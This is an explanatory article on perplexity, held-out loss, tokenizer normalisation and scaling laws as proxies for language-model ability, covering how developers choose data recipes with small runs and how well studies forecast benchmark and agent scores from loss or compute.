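# Perplexity, held-out loss and data efficiency as measures of AI progress, and when they part from real ability

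## What perplexity, held-out loss and data efficiency measure

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Perplexity summarizes those probabilities as one number for a whole body of text, and lower is better. Developers more often quote its logarithm, which is called loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Held-out loss is the loss on text that was kept out of training.

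Developers want a model that can write working software or find the mistake in a proof, but tests of such abilities are slow and expensive, and a half-trained model may fail all of them. Loss is inexpensive to measure and available from the first hour of training, so developers use it as a proxy for these abilities. Data efficiency and compute efficiency measure how much text or computation a training method needs to reach a given loss.

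Whether these proxies can be trusted was mostly a technical question until November 2026. That month Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It published Anthropic's loss curve too, called loss an excellent research tool, and listed three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

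### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. The vocabulary contains common words whole, and the tokenizer builds rare words from several entries. Given any sequence of tokens, the model predicts the next one by assigning a probability to every entry in the vocabulary.

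In pretraining, a model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. If someone types in a question, it may well produce more questions, because the web contains lists of questions.

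Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and keeps it on a task.

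The loss that OpenAI and Anthropic published measures the base model. Kaplan stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two companies could modify the same base model in very different ways and sell products that differ greatly in ability but have the same pretraining loss.

### From probabilities to loss and perplexity

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words and note how probable it makes "chocolate" as the fourth. Do the same for the other words, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average. In symbols, for a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

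$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.2 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91. Their average, the loss, is 2.84 nats per token (nats are the unit for natural logarithms), and the perplexity is $e^{2.84}$, or about 17. The model was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among 17 equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000.

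Claude Shannon's information theory shows that if a predictor gives a token probability $p$, a compressor can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so well-predicted text compresses to a small file. A model's total loss on a document, converted from nats to bits, is the size to which the model could compress that document. This is why Pachocki treats "predictor" and "compressor" as synonyms.

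The perplexity formula leaves open some choices that affect the score, including how much earlier text the model has before each prediction. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* shows the effect with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model that can take in only 1,024 tokens at once. When a set of Wikipedia articles is split into separate blocks of that length, the model starts every block with no context, and its perplexity is 19.44. When the blocks overlap by half, so that nearly every scored token has at least 512 others before it, perplexity falls to 16.44, a 15% improvement with no change to the model or the text.

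### Why the text must be held out

A model with enough parameters can memorise passages from its training set, and may then assign very high probability to each next token in them. Training loss can therefore keep falling after the model has stopped getting better at anything else. Researchers rule out memorisation as the explanation for a low loss by using held-out data, which is text kept out of training and used only to measure loss.

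It is hard to keep test text out of a training set that includes a large share of the public web, because copies, quotations and near-duplicates are common. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the manual for a scoring tool from an open project that trains language models, warns that web and code samples may contain passages a model saw in training. It advises treating a surprising score on a single document as a hypothesis until somebody has checked where the document came from. Private text is safer because a web crawler is unlikely to have collected it. OpenAI, for example, measured its published losses on code from its own codebase.

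Held-out loss also depends on the text used to measure it. A model can predict news articles well and medical notes badly, so its overall loss depends on the mix. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) noted in *Paloma* that researchers commonly report perplexity on held-out data as a whole, even though such data contains many domains. They built a benchmark that scores 546 domains separately. "The loss of model X" is therefore shorthand for its loss on a particular text, with a particular amount of context and a particular tokenizer.

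### Comparing models that cut text differently

Tokenizer differences distort careless comparisons of loss the most, because loss is an average per token and two models may split the same text into different tokens. For example, model A's tokenizer might split 1,000 bytes of text (a byte holds one plain English letter) into 250 tokens, while model B's splits it into 300.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
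| Tokens | 250 | 300 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Total loss (nats) | 225 | 240 |
| Total loss (bits) | 325 | 346 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.346 |

Model B has a lower loss per token than model A, but its total loss over the text is higher, so it is the worse predictor. It made more predictions, and each was easier, since the second half of a word is seldom surprising after the first. Used as compressors, A would shrink the 1,000 bytes to about 41 bytes and B to about 43.

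The remedy is to divide by something that both models share. Bits per byte converts the total loss to bits and divides by the length of the original text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T \times L}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}.$$

Marin's tool compares two models on the same documents, which each model splits with its own tokenizer. The tool maps each model's token losses onto the underlying bytes, then reports which model did better on each slice of text and by how much.

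Taylor and McCoy took a slightly different route with what they call the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark. They keep perplexity as the unit but restate every model's score as if it had used one reference tokenizer. If model B produces $n_B$ tokens where the reference produces $n_A$, then

$$\text{normalised perplexity} = \text{perplexity}_B^{\,n_B/n_A}.$$

In the example above, B's perplexity rises from 2.23 to 2.61 when converted to A's tokens, compared with 2.46 for A. Both methods divide each model's total loss by a fixed length, so they always rank models in the same order.

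Taylor and McCoy applied the formula to 18 base models on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 as the reference. The Mixtral models, from the French company Mistral, needed 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3 for the same text, which lowered their raw perplexity. Mixtral 8x7B had a raw perplexity of 4.10, better than the 4.74 of Google's Gemma 3 27B, but after normalisation it was slightly worse, at 4.99 against 4.90. The correction raised Mixtral's perplexity by more than 21%, and a change that large could reverse many published rankings. The problem is worse in comparisons between languages, because a tokenizer built mainly on English splits other scripts into many small, easily guessed fragments.

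Normalisation puts losses in a common unit but does not remove other problems with comparing models. Taylor and McCoy found that Llama 4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion parameters on each token, predicted the articles worse than the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Its tokenizer split the articles into almost exactly as many tokens as Llama 3's did, so the token count cannot explain the gap. They attribute it to an inefficient design. That may be right, but a training mix with less encyclopedia prose would produce the same result, and testing on a single corpus cannot distinguish the two explanations. Public Wikipedia text is also not strictly held out, since most developers train on Wikipedia.

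The companies' published curves may have the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and an uncorrected curve would understate the progress between the two models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's caution that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

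### The floor under the loss

No model will ever reach a loss of zero on fresh text, because some of the text is unpredictable. If a file records a thousand tosses of a fair coin, the best possible predictor gives each side a probability of one half and has a loss of one bit per toss. Ordinary text also contains many unpredictable details, such as the surname of a new character in a novel, the digits of a phone number, or a programmer's choice between `count` and `total`.

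Information theory splits the expected loss accordingly:

$$L = H + D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains even for a predictor with the true probabilities. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of the model's probabilities being wrong. It is never negative. Better training shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. (More context can lower the floor itself, since a surname is no longer a surprise once an earlier page has mentioned it. The floor goes with a text and an amount of context.)

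Nobody knows the value of the floor, $H$. Calculating it would require the true probability of every continuation, but each document shows only one continuation at each point. A model's loss gives only an upper bound, so the floor is at or below the best score so far. If a model's loss is 0.60 nats per token and the floor is 0.55, a further drop of 0.05 would close the whole gap. If the floor is 0.20, the same drop would close an eighth of it. The loss curve looks the same in both cases, which makes it harder to judge progress from how fast the curve falls.

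### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or compute. One widely used form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The middle term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the last is the penalty for a finite amount of training text. The exponents $a$ and $b$ determine how quickly these penalties shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers train a number of smaller models and fit the five constants $E$, $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ to their losses.

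Some made-up values show how the formula behaves. If $E$ is 0.50, the size penalty is 0.10 and the data penalty is 0.20, the loss is 0.80. If both exponents are 0.3, ten times as much text halves the data penalty, because $10^{0.3}$ is almost exactly 2, and the loss falls to 0.70. The next tenfold increase lowers it only to 0.65. Even with infinite text, this model's loss would be 0.60, because the size penalty would remain. The formula therefore implies diminishing returns. Developers can also use it to decide how to split a computing budget between model size and data, since the computation for a training run grows roughly with $N$ times $D$.

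$E$ is at best an estimate of the text's entropy. It comes from extending a curve far beyond any trained model, and it describes one family of models on one dataset. $E$ would also include any loss from a weakness in the design that more size or data cannot fix, so a better design could reach a loss below $E$.

A fit that leaves out the floor gives impossible results when extended far enough. Taylor and McCoy fitted a straight line, on logarithmic axes, to the 13 models in their set that use all their parameters on every token, and found that each doubling of parameters cut normalised perplexity by about 18.5%. The line fits well from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. At about 4.4 trillion, however, it reaches a perplexity of 1, which would mean predicting every word of every article with certainty.

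### Efficiency at a fixed loss

Data efficiency is how little training data a method needs to reach a given loss. To compare two methods, researchers choose a target loss and take the ratio of the tokens each method needs to reach it. Compute efficiency is the same comparison with arithmetic operations instead of tokens. A method can improve one while worsening the other. For example, training on the same documents several times requires less text but more computation.

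Stating progress in this way turns small differences in loss into large differences in resources. In the made-up example, suppose a new method lowers the loss by 2.5%, from 0.80 to 0.78, with the same data and model size. To match it, the old method would have to cut its data penalty from 0.20 to 0.18, which takes 1.4 times as much text. This multiple also depends on the unknown floor, $E$. If $E$ had been 0.60 and the data penalty 0.10, matching the same improvement would have taken 2.1 times as much text.

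An efficiency claim also depends on what the two methods are said to match on. According to Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I* (October 2026), a model the company trained directly on bytes, with no fixed tokenizer, matches an open-source model of 3 billion parameters with a tenth of the compute and data. If "matches" refers to loss, this is efficiency as defined above, and the comparison has to be in bits per byte because one of the models has no tokens. If it refers to test scores, the claim is about ability, and the two losses might be quite different.

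### Four uses of a proxy

Choosing between designs is the least demanding use of a proxy, because the proxy only has to rank them correctly. Patel (2026) describes building a language model as a long series of comparative decisions about which body of text, architecture and post-training recipe to use. A developer who trains two small models and keeps the one with the lower loss can make a sound decision even if the size of the gap is misleading.

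Before paying for a large training run, a developer fits a scaling law to smaller, cheaper runs and uses it to predict the loss the large run should reach. Kaplan cites forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining as an example of what loss is useful for. Such a forecast requires the scaling law to hold beyond the range where it has been tested. To forecast test scores, the developer also needs to know how loss relates to those scores.

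Tracking progress over several years is also difficult because other parts of model development change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed held-out set. The fixed set makes the losses comparable, but a given loss may not correspond to the same ability in 2026 as in 2022, when developers did far less with a base model after pretraining.

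Pachocki proposes using loss to set a limit, which is its most demanding use. As Kaplan summarises the proposal, each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Loss would have to be roughly comparable between companies and over time. It would also have to remain informative when the people under the limit have a strong incentive to find ability that the loss does not reflect. Goodhart's law describes this problem: a measure tends to lose its value once it is made a target. Evidence that loss is a good guide for choosing an architecture is therefore only weak evidence that it would make a good limit.

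Loss is a proxy for ability, but the two don't always move together. Loss can fall with no gain in ability, for instance because a model has become better at predicting the licence notices at the top of code files. Patel notes that models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a downstream task, which tests ability rather than text prediction. Ability can also rise while loss stays the same. Ivanov quantified this last case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, scores rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of open models generally (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35%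 to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the closed models of the leading companies.

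## How developers pick proxies and forecast test scores from them

Developers compare different mixes of training text on small models and use the results to choose the mix for a frontier model, rather than training the frontier model twice.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. A data team draws up candidate data recipes, each specifying which sources of text to use and in what proportions, how strictly to filter out poor pages, and how many near-duplicates to delete. The team trains a small model on each recipe, using the same settings, and ranks the recipes by how well the models do, often by their loss on held-out text. A training team then tunes the settings for the winning recipe, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Before paying for the large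 run, the company can also use a scaling law to predict its loss.

Choosing data this way only works if the recipe that wins on small models also wins on a large one.

### GPT-4's forecasts

OpenAI gave an early public demonstration of this kind of forecasting with GPT-4. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), extensive tuning is impractical for a run that large, so the company built training methods that behave predictably as models grow. It fitted a scaling law relating loss $L$ to compute $C$, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, to models trained the same way with up to 10,000 times less compute. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the loss falls toward the floor $c$ as compute increases. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using its partial results, OpenAI forecast with high accuracy the final loss on its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data.

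OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems marked by automated tests. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, recount that OpenAI fitted a power law to runs with 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4 and extrapolated from it. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests. The average followed a smooth curve, although more compute did not steadily improve results on some individual problems.

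Conditions favoured an accurate forecast, because the small models shared GPT-4's training methods and an average over many problems is much steadier than the result on any one of them. The forecast also covered only one model trained with one recipe, so its accuracy doesn't show whether another recipe would have done better.

### How often small runs pick the right recipe

Measuring how often small runs mislead requires training large models on the rejected recipes too. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. (A seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the text.) For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, they checked whether the winner among the small models also won at 1 billion parameters. They judged the large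 models by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

Ranking the recipes with models of 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and each of these small runs used about 2% of the compute of a run at the target size.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small models per recipe and extrapolating to the target size. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size. This is a little surprising, because fitted curves can in principle predict when a recipe that does worse at small sizes will overtake another at larger ones, which a ranking at one size cannot do. The trends in their data often cross, but true crossings are hard to tell from noise, and noise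 in the small runs also distorts the fitted curves.

The 80% average also hides large differences between tests. Small models can rank recipes for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the target run. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the rankings were little better than chance until the models had reached the target size. How reliable a ranking is depends largely on how much scores differ between recipes compared with how much they vary when researchers retrain on the same recipe with another seed. At 1 billion parameters, changing only the seed can produce a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

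Wang and colleagues object that such comparisons use the same training settings for every recipe, although each recipe has its own best learning rate and a company would tune the settings for whichever one it chose. Wang and colleagues trained one model of 125 million parameters on DCLM, a public web dataset, and another on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of duplicates. The original DCLM gave lower loss and better test scores at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at a slightly higher rate.

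They then compared 23 recipes, tuning the larger models separately for each one, which brought the project to more than 20,000 training runs. When the small models used standard learning rates, the rank correlation between their ordering of the recipes and that of the tuned larger models was below 0.75. With much lower learning rates, it rose above 0.92. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these correlations correspond to about 78% and 88% of pairs in the right order. The first figure is close to the DataDecide result. At the standard rates, a team that carried only its top few recipes forward could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

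A single training step shows why the learning rate matters. To a good approximation, the step changes the loss on the validation text (the held-out text used for the ranking) by

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the recipe's own text, $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient on the validation text, and $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how well learning from the recipe carries over to the validation text. The second is usually a penalty for overshooting, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose recipe A has a carry-over ($g_{\text{val}} \cdot g$) of 10 and a curvature ($g^{\top} H g$) of 100, and recipe B has 8 and 20. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.095 and B by 0.079. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.5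 and B by 0.7, so B becomes the better recipe.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. But models trained that way learn little, and the ranking of recipes mostly reflects how closely each one resembles the validation text. Their validation text was the Pile, a public collection of mixed text, so a recipe that resembles it has an advantage whether or not it teaches a model anything else. The rankings also improved on most of their five test benchmarks, which suggests that resemblance to the Pile was a reasonable guide in this case. Their largest models had 1 billion parameters, and nobody outside the leading companies has published a comparable test at the sizes where these decisions cost the most.

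### From compute to loss to a test score

Most attempts to forecast a test score go through loss: they predict loss from compute, then convert loss into a score.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, did this with 104 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They forecast the loss of two of the largest runs from experiments that took 300 times less compute. To get from loss to scores, they used a curve of the form

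$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b,$$

where $y$ is the error rate on the tests and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Since $e^{L}$ is the perplexity, this is a power law in perplexity. It forecast the error rate averaged over a set of tasks, from experiments with 20 times less compute than the target runs. The forecast of scores thus used fifteen times as much compute as the forecast of loss, and it covered only an average.

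Later, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) set out to predict how two models from the Allen Institute for AI would score on individual tasks. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. For their forecasts they used a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four training lengths for each size. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two target models.

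Instead of loss on general text they used a task loss, which is the bits per byte that a model needs for the right answer, given the question. They fitted the usual scaling law to predict task loss from model size and data. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy,

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b,$$

because a weak model scores at the level of guessing and a strong one levels off near 100%. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percentage points.

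| Benchmark | Questions | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 48.4 | 49.0 | −0.6 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 81.2 | 82.0 | −0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 82.5 | 81.3 | +1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 58.7 | 59.9 | −1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 75.7 | 72.6 | +3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 44.2 | 49.4 | −5.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 76.6 | 84.6 | −8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 51.5 | 61.9 | −10.4 |

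For both target models, the forecasts on the first four benchmarks were within about 2 points. On the other four, they were off by 6.9 points on average. Bhagia and colleagues had also set aside two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because scores on them did not rise steadily within the ladder. So the method forecast four of the ten candidate benchmarks well.

The small number of test questions cannot explain the worst misses. On ARC-Challenge, chance variation in which questions the test contains would typically move the score by about 1.4 points, but the forecast was off by more than 10. Both steps of the forecast added error. The scaling law put the task loss 7% too high, and the S-curve gave an accuracy 7.6% too low even when it started from the true loss. Together, the two steps produced a forecast 16.9% below the actual score.

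Bhagia and colleagues also tried ordinary held-out loss, measured on a web dataset called C4, in place of task loss. It made the forecasts worse on MMLU and HellaSwag but far better on ARC-Challenge, where the relative error for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 16.9% to 1.4%. Averaged over the eight tasks, C4 loss had a relative error of 3.0% for the smaller target model and 5.4% for the larger, compared with 5.9% and 6.1% for task loss. They kept task loss because they cared most about MMLU. On these figures, C4 loss was at least as good for forecasting scores as a loss built for each task. But a developer has to choose between the two before knowing the target model's scores, and the experiment doesn't show which to choose for a new test.

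### Why the same loss can give different scores

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give wrong answers. Suppose a question has four options and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.4. If it gives each wrong option 0.2, it picks the right answer. If it gives one wrong option 0.5 and the other two 0.05 each, it picks the wrong answer. The loss on the right answer is 0.92 nats in both cases. Loss depends only on the probability the model gives the text that actually follows, but accuracy also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

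They measured how much this matters with five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. When the score was the log-probability of the right answer, about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge had a correlation above 0.75. That fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, which made the score depend on the wrong answers too. Marking each answer simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, varies smoothly but did no better than the rescaled probabilities, because including the wrong answers had already lost the information about compute.

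Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not average out over a large test, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to beating the right answer, so gains and losses need not cancel. Yet the ladder forecast MMLU to within a point without information about wrong answers. The two results are compatible if models that share a recipe and an architecture tend to make similar mistakes. The S-curve then reflects the typical behaviour of the wrong answers in that family, and may not hold for another family.

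Bhagia and colleagues tried one way of including the wrong answers in the forecast, replacing the loss on the right answer with a loss computed over all the options. The relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to 18.3%. But they still used a single average for the whole test. Schaeffer and colleagues think a forecast would need a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, and they are unsure whether anyone can fit such trends well enough to extrapolate. The probability of the wrong options generally rises with compute, as does that of the right one, but it can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer.

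### Emergence as an effect of the metric

The choice of metric can also affect whether models show emergence, in which abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Earlier researchers found many tasks on which small models scored near zero and larger ones abruptly did well. If abilities generally developed this way, forecasts from small models would be hopeless. Schaeffer and colleagues point to later work showing that some of these jumps come from how researchers score answers, or from using too few questions to detect a low success rate.

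Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right half of the time, independently, it succeeds on about one attempt in a thousand. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Accuracy per token has improved steadily, but test scores stay near zero for a long stretch and then rise sharply. A developer who tracks accuracy per token can see the improvement from the start.

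*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work on jumps in performance that remain sudden whichever metric researchers use. Even when a smoother metric shows steady progress, the sharp rise in fully correct answers may matter more to users, because a program with nine correct lines out of ten is of no use to them.

### Smoother substitutes for accuracy

Smoother metrics are clearly better than accuracy for choosing between training recipes. A small model may fail every problem in a coding test whichever recipe it was trained on, so accuracy cannot distinguish the recipes. But a better recipe can still raise the probability the model gives to a correct solution from one in a billion to one in a million, and developers can measure that difference.

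Magnusson and colleagues tested this by ranking recipes on the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for its length. On two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, rankings based on small models' accuracy had been barely better than chance. Ranking by probability correctly predicted which of two recipes would produce the more accurate large model about 80% of the time. With such metrics, 0.01% of the target compute was enough to get more than 80% of these predictions right on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the two coding benchmarks.

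Scoring the small models by probability did not help on two mathematics benchmarks unless the researchers also scored the large models that way, which makes the forecast easier because it no longer has to predict accuracy. As the small models approached the target size, their accuracy became the better predictor.

At small sizes, the total probability of all the answer options was as good a proxy as the probability of the right answer. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much text on the subject a model was trained on. A small model trained on a lot of biology text gives a higher probability to every option in a biology question, including the false ones. The total can therefore help predict which recipe will produce a larger model that does well on biology questions, but it doesn't show that the small model can answer them.

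### Do most tasks scale predictably?

Lourie and colleagues examined 46 tasks individually, using the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained. As loss fell, performance improved smoothly along the expected curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it worsened, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to classify.

They also found that the choice of held-out text can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another public dataset, using the same models and test scores with each held-out text. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching the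 held-out text reversed the order of the two datasets.

Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in both that earlier study and DataDecide. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in the older data but followed a clean curve in DataDecide, which used more answer options per question. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide, but the models there covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore turn out to be predictable with a wider range of models.

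Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, disagree that test scores are inherently hard to forecast. They leave loss out and fit accuracy directly to training compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

$Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. The formula has two constants to fit, $A$ and $\alpha$, and gives an S-shaped curve that rises toward 100%. The team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and scored the models on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the curve to the runs that used less compute and forecast the runs that used more, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The largest average error on any benchmark was 5.6 points, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In a comparison on the team's own data, this formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the forecast through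 loss had errors of 4.4 and 4.7.

The largest run the Apple team predicted used only 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in its fit, while Bhagia and colleagues' target models used about 80 and 200 times as much as the biggest model in their ladder. For these targets, Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy directly from model size and data. The average relative error was slightly larger than with their two-step method (6.8% against 5.9% for the smaller target), but they had only 16 models to fit the direct formula's seven constants, which put that method at a disadvantage. Nobody has yet shown that the two-constant formula works over a hundredfold increase in compute.

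The two groups also studied different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, used well-known benchmarks, and excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They state that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. When they trained on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. Lourie and colleagues included tasks on which the available models may never have reached that threshold. The studies support modest extrapolation of scores on a familiar test, once models have begun to succeed at it and as long as the recipe stays the same. They give much less support for forecasting when an ability will first appear.

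### Forecasting agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. Agents' scores are harder to forecast than multiple-choice scores because the software around the model also affects the result, and outsiders usually don't know the leading models' loss or training compute.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, dealt with the missing data by using release dates. They compared six methods on 38 models, fitting curves to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones at the frontier. The most accurate method predicted a general ability score from the release date and then converted it into a benchmark score. The general score was the first principal component of the models' benchmark results, a single number that captures most of the variation between models. Its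 typical error was about 8 percentage points. The second most accurate method, with an error of 9.5 points, used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Predicting benchmark scores directly from release dates gave an error of 12.5 points.

This method has the same two steps as the ladder, but uses a general ability score in place of loss. Using two steps improved the forecasts here, though it made them worse in the Apple experiments. One likely reason is that the general score draws on many tests, which makes the forecast more stable when each test has only a few frontier models to fit. The evidence is thin, however, because some of the test periods were only two months long.

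In early 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used the Arena ratings to forecast agents' scores for January 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, they predicted 54% for agents with simple supporting software and 87% for the best available systems. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, they predicted 55% and 66%, respectively. They expected agents to match the human expert baseline on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research engineering, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had not accounted for new reasoning models, which compute for longer before answering.

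The 33-point gap between the two SWE-Bench forecasts is larger than the typical error of any of the six methods. It comes from the supporting software and the number of attempts it allows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple software and 62% with the best public software known to use it. A forecast based on the base model's loss would be the same in both cases, because the model is the same.

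### When to trust a forecast

A close fit to past models is weak evidence that a formula will predict larger ones. Krajewski and colleagues found that on ARC-Challenge, an S-curve based on loss fit the smaller runs better than one of their direct formulas but then predicted the larger runs poorly. Better evidence comes from fixing a forecast before the large run produces any results and scoring it afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's loss. Publishing the forecast in advance would be better still, because a company that announces forecasts only after the run can leave out the ones that failed.

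The test of a forecasting method has to match its intended use. A method that has worked over a sevenfold increase in compute may fail over a thousandfold increase, and one that has worked for an average of many tests may fail for a single dangerous skill. The method's record should include the tasks that the forecasters dropped. It should also include a comparison with something simpler, because in DataDecide eight kinds of scaling law failed to beat a plain ranking of small models.

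A forecast also needs a realistic range of error. Repeating the small runs with new seeds, learning rates and held-out text would show how much the forecast depends on arbitrary choices. Bhagia and colleagues propose a warning sign that takes less compute to check: how much the task loss fluctuates over the last ten saved versions of the largest small model. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in predicting accuracy from loss. That figure depends heavily on Winogrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. The correlation for the other nine tasks is only about 0.33, so a stable task loss is weak evidence that the forecast will be accurate.

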